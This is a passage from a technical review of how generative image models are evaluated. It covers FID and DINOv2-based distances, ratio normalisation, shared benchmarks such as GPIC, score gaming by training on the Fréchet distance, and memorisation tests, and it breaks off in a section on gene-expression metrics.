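The name "FD-DINOv2" does not specify which DINOv2 network the evaluator used. Yang and colleagues used the large version, and Vashist and colleagues used the giant one. SiT-XL/2 scores 112 with the large network and 151 with the giant one, and JiT-H scores 61 and 80. Across the seven models without fine-tuning that were scored with both networks, the scores are 25% to 45% higher with the giant one. Sample size cannot explain the difference, because the evaluation with the giant network used the larger sample, which would be expected to lower the score. Both evaluations rank the seven models in the same order, so the choice of network causes problems mainly when one paper copies a number from another.

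Different implementations of Inception can cause a similar problem for FID, as they did for the Inception Score on CIFAR-10.

The reference set may contain training images or held-out ones. ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs have an FID of 1.68 against the training set in the evaluation by Yang and colleagues. A comparable set of 50,000 training photographs, also with 50 from each class, has an FID of 0.76 in the evaluation by Vashist and colleagues. Using training images as the reference therefore favours copies of them over new real photographs. Inception may contribute to this difference because it was trained on the training images. Training photographs also have a much higher Inception Score than validation photographs, which suggests that the network's predictions are more confident for images it was trained on.

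The settings used to generate images also change a model's score, even when its weights stay the same. DiT-XL/2 has an FID of 3.36 with 50 sampling steps, 2.07 with 125 and 1.92 with 250. IMM with four steps has an FID of 2.19, which is better than DiT-XL/2 with 50 steps but worse than DiT-XL/2 with 250. Guidance can have an even larger effect, as it did when Stein and colleagues compared two DiT versions. A competing model can therefore look weak in a paper because it was run with poor settings.

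### What do shared toolkits fix?

Parmar and colleagues released clean-fid, a program that resizes every image with a filter whose width adapts to the amount of shrinking. They also recommend standard procedures for rounding and compression. If two papers use clean-fid on the same images and reference set, differences in resizing code should disappear. The program cannot undo earlier damage to the images, and users still choose the number of samples and the generator's settings.

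Stein and colleagues released code, dgm-eval, with their study of 41 models. It computes many metrics with several encoders, which makes it easier to check whether a ranking depends on the encoder, but researchers can still report only the combination of metric and encoder that favours their model.

*EvalGIM* (Hall, Mañas and colleagues, 2024) covers more of the evaluation process for text-to-image models. The library uses shared code to generate images, load datasets and compute scores. Users can control random seeds and test a range of guidance strengths, which helps them tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or better settings. The library also supports four collections of real images, including ImageNet and COCO, and Hall and colleagues found that the ranking of models sometimes differed across datasets.

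EvalGIM reduces the collections to the same size when comparing across datasets, in one exercise to 15,000 images each. This removes a large and avoidable difference, but the bias still differs between datasets because K depends on how varied the images are. With a K of 41,000, FID would be about 2.7 too high at 15,000 images. Differences in K probably help explain why Lucic and colleagues found a higher FID between sets of real CIFAR-10 images than between sets of real handwritten digits. Estimating FID∞ separately for each dataset would remove most of the bias, but the resulting distances would still have no common unit.

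### What does a paper need to report?

Another researcher can reproduce a score only if the paper specifies every choice that affects it:

- The exact model weights, the sampling method and number of steps, and the strength of any guidance or truncation. The paper should also explain how the researchers chose these settings, for example by looking for the best FID.
- The number of generated images, and how many came from each class or text prompt.
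- The reference images, including their number and whether they come from the training set or a held-out set. A score for held-out real images under the same procedure is also useful.
- Every crop and resize, with the filter and software version, and the file format and compression setting for both real and generated images.
- The encoder's exact weights, its input size and the layer that supplies the features. "DINOv2" or "Inception" is not specific enough.
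- The formula and its settings, such as k for precision and recall or the kernel for MMD. One name can cover several formulas, as it does with "Wasserstein distance" in biology.
- The average and spread over repeated runs. Generating new images from one trained model tests something different from training the model again, so the paper should specify which of these the researchers repeated.

Researchers can also publish the feature vectors. For 50,000 images with 2,048 Inception features each, these take up about 410 megabytes at 32-bit precision. Anyone could then estimate FID∞ or compute a different distance from these features without running the generator again. Testing another encoder or resizing method would require the images.

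## Can results on different datasets be put on one scale?

Other researchers can reproduce a score published with all these details, but they can't compare it directly with a score from another dataset. An FID of 5 on ImageNet is about three times the 1.68 that ImageNet's own validation photographs get. An FID of 5 on faces might be close to what real faces get or several times worse, and researchers would have to measure real faces under the same protocol to find out. The scores may also differ because the Inception encoder responds less to flaws in faces than to flaws in the objects ImageNet covers.

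### Dividing by the distance of real images

The main remedy is to divide a generator's distance by the distance that held-out real images get. Yang and colleagues call the result the FD ratio, or FDr:

FDr = FD(generated images, training images) ÷ FD(validation images, training images)

Dividing a generator's distance by the validation images' distance removes the encoder's numerical scale, which affects both distances equally. Validation images score exactly 1 under every encoder. The one-step generator pMF-H has an FID of 2.29, which gives a ratio of 1.37. Under SigLIP2, a network trained on captioned images, the distance is 9.27 for pMF-H and 0.60 for the validation images, so the ratio is about 15.

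Yang and colleagues average the ratios from six encoders (Inception-v3, ConvNeXt-v2, DINOv2, MAE, SigLIP2 and CLIP) into a score called FDr⁶. REPA-E has an FID of 1.17, which is better than that of the validation photographs, but its FDr⁶ is 3.04. Yang and colleagues recommend FDr⁶ as a more robust automatic score than FID, but not as a replacement for human judgement.

They also interpret a ratio of 2 as "perceptually twice as far" from the training set. This is too literal because the Fréchet formula adds up squared differences. If every difference in the feature means doubled, that part of the distance would quadruple.

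To compare datasets, an evaluator would measure both distances again on each dataset, using the same encoder and the same number of images throughout. Lucic and colleagues published the numbers needed for a rough version of this. They compared 10,000 test images with 10,000 generated images and with 10,000 real training images. The table shows the ratios for WGAN, a GAN that learns by reducing a Wasserstein distance, and WGAN GP, which adds a penalty to stabilise training.

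| Dataset | FID of real images | WGAN, FID | WGAN, ratio | WGAN GP, FID | WGAN GP, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 1.25 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 20.3 | 16.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2.60 | 21.5 | 8.3 | 24.5 | 9.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.19 | 55.2 | 10.6 | 55.8 | 10.8 |
| CelebA (faces) | 2.27 | 41.3 | 18.2 | 30.0 | 13.2 |

WGAN does worst on CIFAR-10 by FID, but worst on faces by the ratio. The ratio doesn't change the order of the two models within a dataset, because both FIDs are divided by the same number.

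### How much of the denominator is sampling error?

The FIDs of real images in the table are almost entirely sampling error, because each dataset's training and test images should follow nearly the same distribution. With 50,000 images per set instead of 10,000, the real-image FID for CelebA would fall from 2.27 to about 0.45. WGAN's FID would fall only from 41.3 to about 39.5, so its ratio to the real-image FID would rise from 18 to about 87. Ratios are comparable only if every dataset uses the same number of images, and even then a ratio of 18 is meaningful only for that number of images.

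ImageNet's denominator, 1.68, is less fragile. Vashist and colleagues found a sampling error of 0.76 to 0.85 with 50,000 real training photographs. If the denominator includes the same error, that error accounts for about half of it (45% to 51%). This estimate is rough because the values come from two evaluations that used different software.

The generator's own distance contains a similar error, and having the error in both distances pulls their ratio towards 1. Subtracting 0.76 from each distance would raise pMF-H's ratio from 1.37 to 1.66 and lower REPA-E's from 0.70 to 0.45. Better estimators could reduce the problem. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) tested two new estimators on seven ImageNet generators. With 50,000 samples, one or the other had the lowest average error for each of three encoders. In some settings, the ordinary estimate was still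 noticeably too high even with 300,000 samples.

Copying 50,000 training images at random would give a ratio of about 0.5, so a ratio below 1 does not mean that generated images look better than real ones.

### A scale with fixed ends

Some scores need no denominator because both ends of their scale have a fixed meaning. Krimmel, Hartout and colleagues (2025), in *PolyGraph Discrepancy*, propose one for programs that generate graphs, which are networks of points and links such as molecules. They train a classifier to separate real graphs from generated ones and test it on graphs it has not seen. The score is

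√(1 + average of log₂ of the probability given to the correct answer)

A classifier that can only guess gives a probability of 0.5 every time. The base-2 logarithm of 0.5 is −1, so the score is 0. A classifier that is always certain and right scores 1. If it gives one answer a probability of 90% each time and is right 90% of the time, the score is 0.73. If both figures are 60%, the score is 0.17.

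With a perfect classifier, this score would equal the Jensen–Shannon distance, which depends only on the two distributions. Any real classifier gives a lower bound on that distance. Krimmel and colleagues present the score as comparable across different numerical descriptions of the same graphs, which is a weaker claim than comparability across datasets. A small dataset may produce a weak classifier, and therefore a low score that makes the generator look better than it is. Scores near the upper end could also be hard to compare, because a classifier that detects every generated sample gives all generators a score near 1, however much they differ.

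### Averaging the ratios

The choice of average can decide which model wins. The table compares two versions of the generator that Yang and colleagues fine-tuned under different encoders, one tuned with MAE and the other with SigLIP2. (The bias that such tuning introduces is a separate problem.)

| Encoder used for scoring | Distance of validation images | Ratio, tuned with MAE | Ratio, tuned with SigLIP2 |
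|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 1.68 | 3.83 | 4.60 |
| ConvNeXt-v2 | 56.87 | 1.92 | 2.69 |
| DINOv2 | 14.19 | 5.30 | 4.27 |
| MAE | 0.04 | 1.11 | 9.09 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.60 | 14.44 | 3.61 |
| CLIP | 5.60 | 13.19 | 10.84 |
| Arithmetic mean (FDr⁶) | | 6.63 | 5.85 |
| Geometric mean | | 4.49 | 5.16 |

The SigLIP2 version does better on the arithmetic mean of the six ratios, but the MAE version does better on the geometric mean (the sixth root of their product). Leaving out the two encoders used for tuning narrows both gaps but doesn't change which version does better on each mean (6.06 and 5.60 for the arithmetic mean, 4.76 and 4.89 for the geometric).

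Large ratios dominate an arithmetic mean. SigLIP2 and CLIP, which both learned from images with captions, account for 69% of the MAE version's total. The order of the arithmetic means also depends on the denominators. Dividing by the untuned generator's distances instead of the validation images' distances reverses it, giving 0.76 for the MAE version and 0.90 for the SigLIP2 version. The geometric mean ranks the two versions the same way with any set of denominators, because changing a denominator multiplies both results by the same factor.

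That is a good reason to prefer the geometric mean when sampling error may make up half of a denominator. But the geometric mean treats every halving alike. An improvement from 2 to 1 under one encoder cancels a worsening from 10 to 20 under another, although the second change might matter far more to someone looking at the pictures. The same choice arises when the ratios come from six datasets instead of six encoders. If a paper prints the individual ratios, readers can see whether its ranking depends on the type of mean.

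### Ranks depend on who else competes

Averaging each model's ranks under the six encoders avoids denominators. Here the two models tie with a mean rank of 1.5, because each wins under three encoders.

Adding a third model can break the tie in either direction. Yang and colleagues also tuned a version with DINOv2. Adding it puts the MAE version ahead, with a mean rank of 1.83 against 2.00 for the SigLIP2 version. Adding the version tuned with both SigLIP2 and Inception instead puts the SigLIP2 version ahead, with 2.00 against 2.17. The first two models' own results are the same in both cases. Their mean ranks differ because an added model worsens another model's rank only under the encoders where it beats that model, and the two added models do so under different encoders.

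This matters for public leaderboards, where a research group could change the order of two rivals just by submitting another model. Reporting how often each model beats each other model avoids the problem, because the result for a pair depends only on that pair. But these results may not give a consistent ranking, since A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A.

Simionescu and Costa rank models by a stricter rule. They group models by the number of minimum requirements they fail. Within a group, one model beats another only if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one, so a large lead on one metric can't make up for a deficit on another. They repeat the comparison many times with random variation that reflects the uncertainty in each score, then add up the wins. A model's total still depends on which other models are included, and two models with different strengths,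 such as the MAE and SigLIP2 versions, may never beat each other.

### Do rankings carry over to other datasets?

In the best-known early test, a 2017 study, Lucic and colleagues compared seven types of GAN and a variational autoencoder on the four datasets in the first table. The GANs used essentially the same network design. For each model and dataset, the researchers tried 100 random combinations of training settings, chose the one with the best FID and retrained the model with those settings 50 times from different starting points. Reproducing all the experiments would take about 6.85 years on a single graphics processor of the time.

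Model rankings carried over better between some pairs of datasets than others. WGAN GP ranked first of eight models on CelebA (faces) but seventh on MNIST (digits). The rank correlation, calculated from the published averages, is 0.86 between Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 but only 0.07 between MNIST and CelebA, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. These values are imprecise with only eight models, but the MNIST ranking agrees least with those on the other three datasets.

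Results also depended on tuning. A weak algorithm with many attempts could beat a strong one with few, and with a small budget no comparison was statistically significant. Lucic and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the range of scores that a given tuning budget produces, not the best score. In a second experiment, they used Fashion-MNIST to choose narrower ranges of settings and tried only 50 combinations from them on each dataset. These ranges worked well on the other datasets for the non-saturating GAN, the early version of the method, but less well for WGAN. WGAN has a lower average FID than the non-saturating GAN on all four datasets, though by only 0.1 on MNIST. Those averages come from the search with 100 attempts per dataset, so WGAN's lead may depend on that amount of tuning.

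In *DiffusionBench*, Leng, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a comparable test with current methods. They trained 21 diffusion models on ImageNet and again on captioned images, with almost the same set-up otherwise. The models differ mainly in how they compress images before learning to generate them. The researchers used FID to score the ImageNet results, and three benchmarks of whether images match their prompts to score the text-to-image results.

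The correlations between FID and the three text scores ranged from −0.377 to −0.580. Lower FIDs and higher text scores are better, so perfect agreement would be −1. FID therefore agrees only partly with the text scores, accounting for 14% to 34% of their variation. The correlations are also imprecise because they are based on only 21 models. The weakest is compatible with a true value from about −0.70 to 0.07, and the strongest with one from −0.81 to −0.20.

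One model, built on the image encoder SpatialPE-L, has a good FID of 1.86 but the lowest score of the 21 models on the text benchmark GenEval, 0.535. Another, which uses the compression network from Stable Diffusion 3.5, has a worse FID of 2.64 but a higher GenEval score of 0.640. As groups, the newer compressed approaches beat the older ones on both measures, and the older ones beat models that work directly on pixels. Leng and colleagues left the pixel models out of the main calculation because those models' poor results on both tasks would have strengthened the correlation.

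This study changes the inputs and the kind of score along with the dataset, so a model could produce an excellent distribution of images that don't match their prompts. The text-to-image scores are also unstable. Doubling the training time lowered one model's GenEval score from 0.675 to 0.625 and raised another's from 0.632 to 0.679, and these changes weaken any correlation. The evidence supports testing a method on both tasks, but it doesn't show how well an FID ranking on ImageNet predicts an FID ranking on other photographs.

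The FD ratios in the same study show that a ratio still needs a shared protocol. The study's best ImageNet model has an FID of 1.37, and the validation images have an FID of 1.68 in the evaluation by Yang and colleagues. Dividing the two gives 0.82, but the study lists a ratio of 0.89, so at least one of its distances must come from a different calculation.

A less demanding test keeps the categories and changes only the photographs. *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026) scores generators against ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and against ImageNetV2, a second test set with the same thousand classes. It treats a worse result on the second set as a sign that the model depends on the particular images in the first. But ImageNetV2 has only 10,000 images, so sampling error alone would raise the FID.

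### GPIC, a single large benchmark

Researchers can also avoid converting between datasets by all using the same one. *GPIC* provides about 100 million training images, 200,000 validation images and a million test images from Flickr and Wikimedia, under licences that allow research and commercial use. Each image has a caption generated by a vision-language model. The dataset is distributed as fixed image files rather than a list of web addresses, so it doesn't change when links stop working.

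The protocol settles most of the choices that make published scores hard to compare:

- Every model generates 50,000 images from the same 50,000 test captions.
- The reference is the full set of a million test images, with published feature statistics.
- The main score is FD-DINOv2 with one specified version of the network. Precision, recall, density and coverage accompany it.
- All images go through the same crop and the same resizing program.
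- Researchers must disclose any use of DINOv2 features or of FD-DINOv2 in training, and such results count as non-standard. They should also report the use of other large pretrained networks and any rewriting of the captions.

Using held-out images as the reference, instead of the training images usual for ImageNet, can change the outcome of a comparison. Kubaty, Tabor and Struski (2026), in *Same Tokenizer, Better Tokens*, trained the same generator on two different encodings of ImageNet. After 300 passes through the data, their new encoding had a better FID than the standard one against the training images (5.21 versus 5.92), but not against validation images (6.09 versus 6.03). They chose the guidance strength differently for the two comparisons, which may explain part of the change.

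*GPIC* also publishes distances between sets of real images. The last column of the table estimates the distance that sampling error alone would produce. The estimate assumes this error is K × (1/n + 1/N) for separate sets of n and N images, and K × (1/n − 1/N) when the smaller set is part of the larger. The first row gives a K of about 392,000.

| Real images compared with the million test images | Number | FD-DINOv2 | Estimated sampling error |
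|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the test set itself | 50,000 | 7.44 | 7.44 (used to find K) |
| Validation images | 200,000 | 2.37 | 2.35 |
| Small training set | 1 million | 1.60 | 0.78 |
| Medium training set | 10 million | 1.25 | 0.43 |
| Full training set | 100 million | 1.19 | 0.40 |

The validation images are almost exactly as far from the test images as we would expect from sampling error alone. The training sets are all about 0.8 further away than expected, which suggests a small real difference between the training and test images.

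The first generator trained on the collection has an FD-DINOv2 of 76.25, about ten times the 7.44 for a sample of 50,000 real images. That sample comes from the reference set, which lowers its score slightly. A separate sample of the same size should score about 8.2, which would make the ratio about nine. Either way, the score for real images is nearly all sampling error, so the ratio applies only to this sample size. The ratio still helps detect saturation, because once a model scored close to 8, the benchmark could measure almost no further improvement. Precision, by contrast, is nearly the same for the generator (0.942) and real images (0.949).

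### One broad dataset or many narrow ones?

*GPIC* argues for replacing ImageNet because the dataset and its class labels no longer resemble the large, varied collections and text prompts that developers use to train current models. It also argues that several models now have lower FIDs than held-out photographs. But it shows that every model it evaluated on ImageNet still has a higher FD-DINOv2 than real photographs. The low FIDs are therefore a reason to change the encoder, and the case for changing the dataset depends on the first argument.

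With one broad dataset, nobody has to choose denominators, means or ranks, because every model is compared with the same reference. But the weight of each subject still depends on what people uploaded to Flickr and Wikimedia. Suppose a flaw shifts the average features of one kind of image. On a dataset of only that kind, the square of the shift is added directly to the Fréchet distance. If that kind makes up 1% of a broad dataset, the overall average shifts by a hundredth as much, so the squared shift is a ten-thousandth as large. A generator could therefore fail badly on a rare subject with little effect on its score.

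Narrow datasets reveal such failures, but each one requires retraining the models. One pass through GPIC took 320 processor-hours (40 hours on eight processors), and Leng and colleagues needed about as many for each text-to-image model. Small datasets also produce noisier scores, and whoever picks the datasets can influence which model wins.

A large shared collection is the better main test for a method meant for general use, with separate results on a few narrow datasets to show where the ranking changes. For someone who needs a face generator, a test on faces deserves more weight than GPIC or an average over datasets, because the studies by Lucic and colleagues and by Leng and colleagues both include models that do well on one task and poorly on another.

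## What happens when models are tuned to the shared score?

Researchers have been trying to lower FID on ImageNet for nearly a decade. *GPIC* describes the result as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, 12 of the 22 results for existing generators are below 1.68, the FID of real validation photographs. But in the same paper's human study, people preferred the real photographs to the best generator's images.

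Chen used noise images to show that samples can get a better FID than real ones just by matching the reference set's mean and covariance. In another test, Chen matched 2,500 artificial feature vectors in two clusters the same way, and they had an FID of 0.003, compared with 19.5 for real held-out features.

*FeaTok* (2026), which proposes a new way to encode images for generators, says that FID no longer tracks sample quality below 1.68. By convention, it uses different sampling settings for FID than for the six-encoder score FDr⁶, so the two scores are computed on different images from the same model. Choosing settings separately for each score is a mild form of tuning to it. Yang and colleagues went further and trained generators on the Fréchet distance itself.

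### Training on the Fréchet distance

The Fréchet formula is differentiable, so a program can work out how to change a generator's weights to lower the distance. The obstacle is that FID needs tens of thousands of images, while a training step usually handles about a thousand at most. Yang and colleagues therefore keep statistics from earlier batches. Each step works as follows:

1. The generator produces 1,024 images, and a frozen encoder turns them into feature vectors.
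2. The program updates a running mean, μ_new = βμ_old + (1 − β)μ_batch. It does the same for M, the average product of every pair of features, and computes the covariance as Σ = M − μμᵀ.
3. It computes the Fréchet distance between these running statistics and those of the real images.
4. It adjusts the generator to reduce that distance. The old averages count as constants, so only the 1,024 new images need the expensive calculation.

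The best value of β was 0.999, which gives each new batch a weight of 0.1%. On pMF-B, a small one-step generator, this setting lowered FID from 3.31 to 0.81. Using only the current batch raised FID to 3.84.

Yang and colleagues also stored the features of recent images in a queue. With 50,000 images in the queue, FID fell to 0.89. With 500,000, many of the features came from outdated versions of the generator. FID still improved to 1.22, but FDr⁶ worsened from 13.70 to 17.67.

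The table shows pMF-B's FD ratio under each encoder (validation photographs score 1). One tuned version used only Inception, and the other used three encoders.

| Encoder used for scoring | Original | Tuned with Inception | Tuned with SigLIP2, Inception and MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 1.98 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| ConvNeXt-v2 | 1.93 | 1.26 | 0.85 |
| DINOv2 | 10.13 | 7.52 | 4.65 |
| MAE | 13.81 | 8.51 | 2.36 |
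| SigLIP2 | 31.03 | 26.02 | 6.94 |
| CLIP | 23.30 | 21.07 | 9.81 |
| Average (FDr⁶) | 13.70 | 10.81 | 4.20 |

Tuning with Inception improved every ratio, but the generator was still 21 times as far from the training set as real photographs were under CLIP, and 26 times as far under SigLIP2. The three-encoder version had a slightly worse FID, at 0.94, but did much better under the other five encoders.

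With longer training on Inception, the largest versions of three generators all reached an FID of 0.72. Their FDr⁶ values were 4.86, 6.01 and 10.18, a roughly twofold difference that FID did not show. A set of 50,000 real training photographs has a slightly higher FID of 0.76, so the generators' 0.72 is probably almost all sampling error.

### Did the images get better?

Yang and colleagues compared samples from several tuned versions of pMF-B. Every tuned version produced better-looking images than the original model, but the version with the lowest FID did not produce the best ones. Versions tuned with newer encoders had better object structure, although their FIDs were worse than the original's. The researchers judged these samples by eye themselves, because their human study included only models tuned with the three-encoder combination.

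In that study, 17 people cast 2,929 votes, each between two grids of nine images from the same ImageNet class. The voters did not know which model had made which grid, and the left-right order was random. A tie counted as half a win for each side. Some votes compared a tuned model with its original, both starting from the same random noise, and others compared a generator with real photographs.

People preferred the tuned version in all three generator families. The tuned JiT also makes an image in one step, while the original takes 50. However, Yang and colleagues ran every generator with the settings that gave it the best FID. Stronger guidance can make images more convincing while worsening FID, as it did for DiT, so an original model might have won more votes with other settings.

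In a stress test of more aggressive tuning, Yang and colleagues trained pMF-B at 100 times the usual learning rate. The Inception Score rose from 255 to 660 and FID improved to 2.09, but the images had unnatural colours and obvious artefacts, and FDr⁶ rose to 50.66.

The reference images also influence what the generator learns. Yang and colleagues used the same procedure to tune the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on two collections. Its output tended towards photorealism when the reference was three million web photographs. When the reference was 60,000 stylised images made by GPT-4o, the output took on their illustrated look.

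### A visible noise pattern that improves FID

Tuning to a fixed encoder can also degrade images at ordinary learning rates. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdvFD*, froze pMF-B and trained a single noise pattern to lower the FID of its images. The pattern left visible fine-grained artefacts, but FID fell from 3.31 to 2.56. Because the generator was frozen, the whole improvement came from noise that damaged the images while bringing their Inception statistics closer to those of the reference images.

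The same problem appeared when JiT-B was tuned with Inception. Between training steps 50,000 and 75,000, its Inception ratio fell by 29.4% while its CLIP ratio rose by 8.5%, so an evaluator who checked only FID would have kept training.

Gao and colleagues attribute this to the fixed encoder. Any encoder misses some differences between real and generated images, and a generator trained against it for long enough can get worse in those respects. They therefore add an encoder that keeps learning. Training alternates between two steps, much as in a GAN. The generator changes to reduce the distance under all the encoders, and then the learning encoder changes to increase the distance between real and generated images, which exposes differences that the fixed encoders miss.

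The learning encoder could increase the Fréchet distance just by making its features larger, since multiplying every feature by c multiplies the distance by c². To prevent this, Gao and colleagues rescale the features so that those of real images have a mean of zero and a covariance close to the identity matrix, a step called whitening.

The table compares versions of JiT-B, all of which use the fixed encoders SigLIP2, Inception and MAE. The last column averages the ratios for ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP, which were not used in training.

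| Training method | FID | FDr⁶ | Three held-out encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encoders only | 1.00 | 5.53 | 8.45 |
| Fixed encoders, longer training | 1.71 | 7.70 | 8.63 |
| Fixed encoders plus a frozen extra copy of Inception | 1.62 | 11.02 | 8.71 |
| Learning encoder without whitening | 10.69 | 58.50 | 40.54 |
| Learning encoder with whitening | 0.79 | 3.92 | 6.03 |

The learning encoder makes each step slower, so the second row gives the fixed encoders the same total computing time. The extra time made every score worse, including FID, so the problem here was worse training rather than another misleading score. The frozen copy of Inception did not help either, which supports the claim that the second encoder has to keep learning.

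The gain on held-out encoders was 29% to 41% for the three sizes of JiT, but only about 6% and 7% for the two larger sizes of pMF. Gao and colleagues support their claim of better images with samples and Fréchet ratios, which are weaker evidence than human votes. The version in the table also uses the learning-encoder weight that did best on the held-out ratios, so the held-out encoders are not completely independent of the result, even though they played no part in training.

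### When does copying improve a score?

A generator can also get a good score by reproducing its training images. FID on ImageNet uses the training set as its reference, so a model that returned every training image once would score zero.

The advantage of copying depends on the size of the training set. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) compares 50,000 generated faces with the 4,096 photographs used for training, and treats FID as a secondary measure because copying can improve it. The earlier approximation for sampling error gives a rough estimate of the advantage, with ImageNet's K of 41,000 used in place of the value for faces. Random copies of the 4,096 photographs would have an FID of about 41,000 ÷ 50,000, or 0.8. A perfect generator of new faces would score about 41,000 × (1/50,000 + 1/4,096), or 10.8.

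With ImageNet's 1.2 million training images, the same calculation gives 0.82 for copies and 0.85 for new images. Sampling error therefore explains very little of the actual gap between training photographs (0.76) and validation photographs (1.68).

Copying training images improves FID only if the copies represent the whole reference set. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) describes a CIFAR-10 model whose training data contained many duplicates of certain images. About a third of its samples (16,605 of 50,000) were copies, and its FID was 26.46, compared with 3.90 for a control model. Without the duplicated images, its FID was 4.70.

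A reference set that includes images outside the training set can also expose copying. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports on a diffusion model trained on 16,384 CIFAR-10 images and scored against all 60,000. FID improved until the model began to reproduce its training images, then gradually worsened as the outputs became less varied.

*GPIC* uses a held-out reference for this reason, noting that a training-set reference can fail to reveal memorisation. A held-out reference removes the extra reward for exact matches, but it may not reveal memorisation either if the training set is large. By the earlier estimates, 50,000 random copies from *GPIC*'s 100 million training images would have an FD-DINOv2 of about 9, far better than the 76 of the first generator trained on the collection.

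### How can evaluators detect copies?

Detecting copies requires comparing generated images with individual training images. *SolidMark* (2025) distinguishes pixel-level memorisation, in which almost the entire image is identical to a training image, from reconstructive memorisation, in which the content is the same but the pixels differ. Neither has a precise mathematical definition, so researchers must choose a measure of similarity and a threshold. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* counts a sample as a copy if its nearest training image is less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

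Stein and colleagues used a similar relative distance to check the images from their 41 models for copying. Most of the CIFAR-10 models produced exact copies, perhaps partly because the dataset contains many duplicates. They found no conclusive evidence of pixel-level copying on ImageNet, faces or bedrooms. Some ImageNet and bedroom models reproduced training images more loosely, but for DiT-XL/2 this affected fewer than 0.5% of samples. Copying therefore does not explain why the best of these models did well on FD-DINOv2, except perhaps on CIFAR-10. They did not design the search to find images assembled from parts of several training photographs.

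Automatic memorisation scores did worse. Stein and colleagues replaced the training images with test images the models had never seen, so a memorisation score should have dropped. But Alaa and colleagues' authenticity score and the C_T score hardly changed. The authenticity score seems to respond mainly to realism, and C_T mainly to a lack of variety.

Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, explain how this can happen with a test closely related to C_T. The test checks whether generated samples tend to be closer to the training set than held-out real samples are. *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* (2025) gives an artificial example where this test separates copies from new samples even though both have nearly the same Fréchet distance to the training set. But if a model produces only typical samples, they will also be close to the training set, because they are close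 to real data in general.

Majhi and Bagchi demonstrate this with real data from a ten-dimensional Gaussian and a model that samples from a narrower one without access to the training points. Strongly negative test values indicate copying, and this model scored −9.8. A model that did copy a fifth of its samples scored only −3.7.

Their solution is a permutation test that shuffles the labels "training" and "held-out" among the real images. A model that has not memorised anything should be no more likely to generate samples near particular training images than near held-out ones from the same source, so the true labels should give a score similar to those from shuffled labels. To separate copying from milder overfitting, the score counts only generated samples that are extremely close to a real image.

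They tried this test on 29 small generators trained on CIFAR-10 images and set aside one borderline model. The test detected all four that copied heavily and flagged none of the 24 that copied little or nothing, whereas the older test flagged ten of those 24. The table shows how often some of the diffusion models copied.

| Training images | Copies among 500 samples | Different images copied |
|---|---|---|
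| 100 | 483 | 96 |
| 200 | 401 | 128 |
| 500 | 103 | 74 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2 |
| 1,000, with three times as much training | 24 | 21 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 0 |

Copying almost disappeared at 1,000 training images but increased again with longer training, so a large dataset alone does not rule it out. The test used at most 2,000 training images per model, so for the model trained on all 50,000, it could not have detected copies of the other 48,000. The test's guarantee also requires the held-out images to be a random part of the same collection as the training images, and no such split exists for Stable Diffusion.

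### Which checks can researchers still trust?

There is fairly strong evidence that training on the Fréchet distance improved the images. People preferred the tuned models. Tuning pMF-B with three encoders also cut its ratios by more than half under ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP, which were not among the three. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation, because the tuning used only the means and covariances of real features and never gave the generator a real image. The original model could still have memorised some images before tuning.

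These results justify training with the Fréchet distance, but a tuned model's score is still hard to compare with an ordinary model's. The largest JiT, tuned with three encoders, has an FDr⁶ of 2.65, which is better than REPA-E's 3.04, but those three are among the six encoders used in the score. REPA-E is better on the other three, with an average of 3.33 against JiT's 4.44. REPA-E's training also uses a pretrained encoder, but REPA-E leads clearly on CLIP as well (6.28 against 10.37).

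Held-out encoders can therefore show how much of a lead comes from the tuning. They work best if they differ from the training encoders in both data and method, and if researchers don't use them to choose settings. *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation* also found that a generator could score better than real images under any single encoder while its images still looked fake. The paper trains its generator against several encoders and evaluates it with a sliced Wasserstein distance over 14 encoders, a different formula from the training objective. As a further check, it uses PickScore, an automatic predictor of human preferences. Its images scored higher than those of the previous best one-step generator in 71.2% of matched pairs.

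When papers disclose this tuning, readers know which scores to discount. *GPIC* treats results from models trained with DINOv2 features as non-standard, and adds that DINOv2 may have been trained on some of the test images. But readers can't tell from a disclosure what a model would have scored without the tuning, and models can be tuned to any new automatic score too. Yang and colleagues ran their human study partly because they worried that FDr⁶ might just be a broader metric that a model could exploit. Human votes comparing the tuned JiT with REPA-E would help settle which of the two rankings of these models is right.

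## Do shared protocols work for data other than photographs?

Anyone can say which of two generated photographs looks better, but few people can tell by looking whether the activity levels of 5,000 genes or the links in a large network are realistic. Fields that work with such data depend heavily on automatic scores, and many have adopted the image-evaluation method of combining an encoder with a distance. Krimmel and colleagues mention materials, video and audio among the fields with adapted versions.

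### Gene expression

Single-cell sequencing produces one number per gene for each cell, measuring how active that gene is. The data usually cover 5,000 to 20,000 genes, or 2,000 to 5,000 if researchers keep only the most variable ones. Generative models for these data often predict how cells will respond to a perturbation, such as a drug or a change to a gene. Cells can respond to the same perturbation in different ways, so the average response may not match any real cell. Researchers therefore compare whole distributions of cells.

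Rubbi, Di Francesco and colleagues (2026), in *A Standardized Framework for Evaluating Gene Expression Generative Models*, surveyed 12 influential methods and found no two with the same evaluation protocol. In their table, nine report how far predicted expression levels are from measured ones, eight report a Wasserstein distance, and six report a correlation. Waddington-OT and PRESCIENT both report only a Wasserstein distance, but one computes it from 30 numbers per cell and the other from 100.

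The name "Wasserstein distance" covers at least three calculations in this field:

- Some papers compute a one-dimensional distance for each gene separately and average the results.
- Others compare all the genes together with the Sinkhorn algorithm, which finds an approximate pairing of cells quickly. Its result depends on a smoothing setting that papers often leave out.
- Others find the exact best pairing, but only for a subset of the cells.

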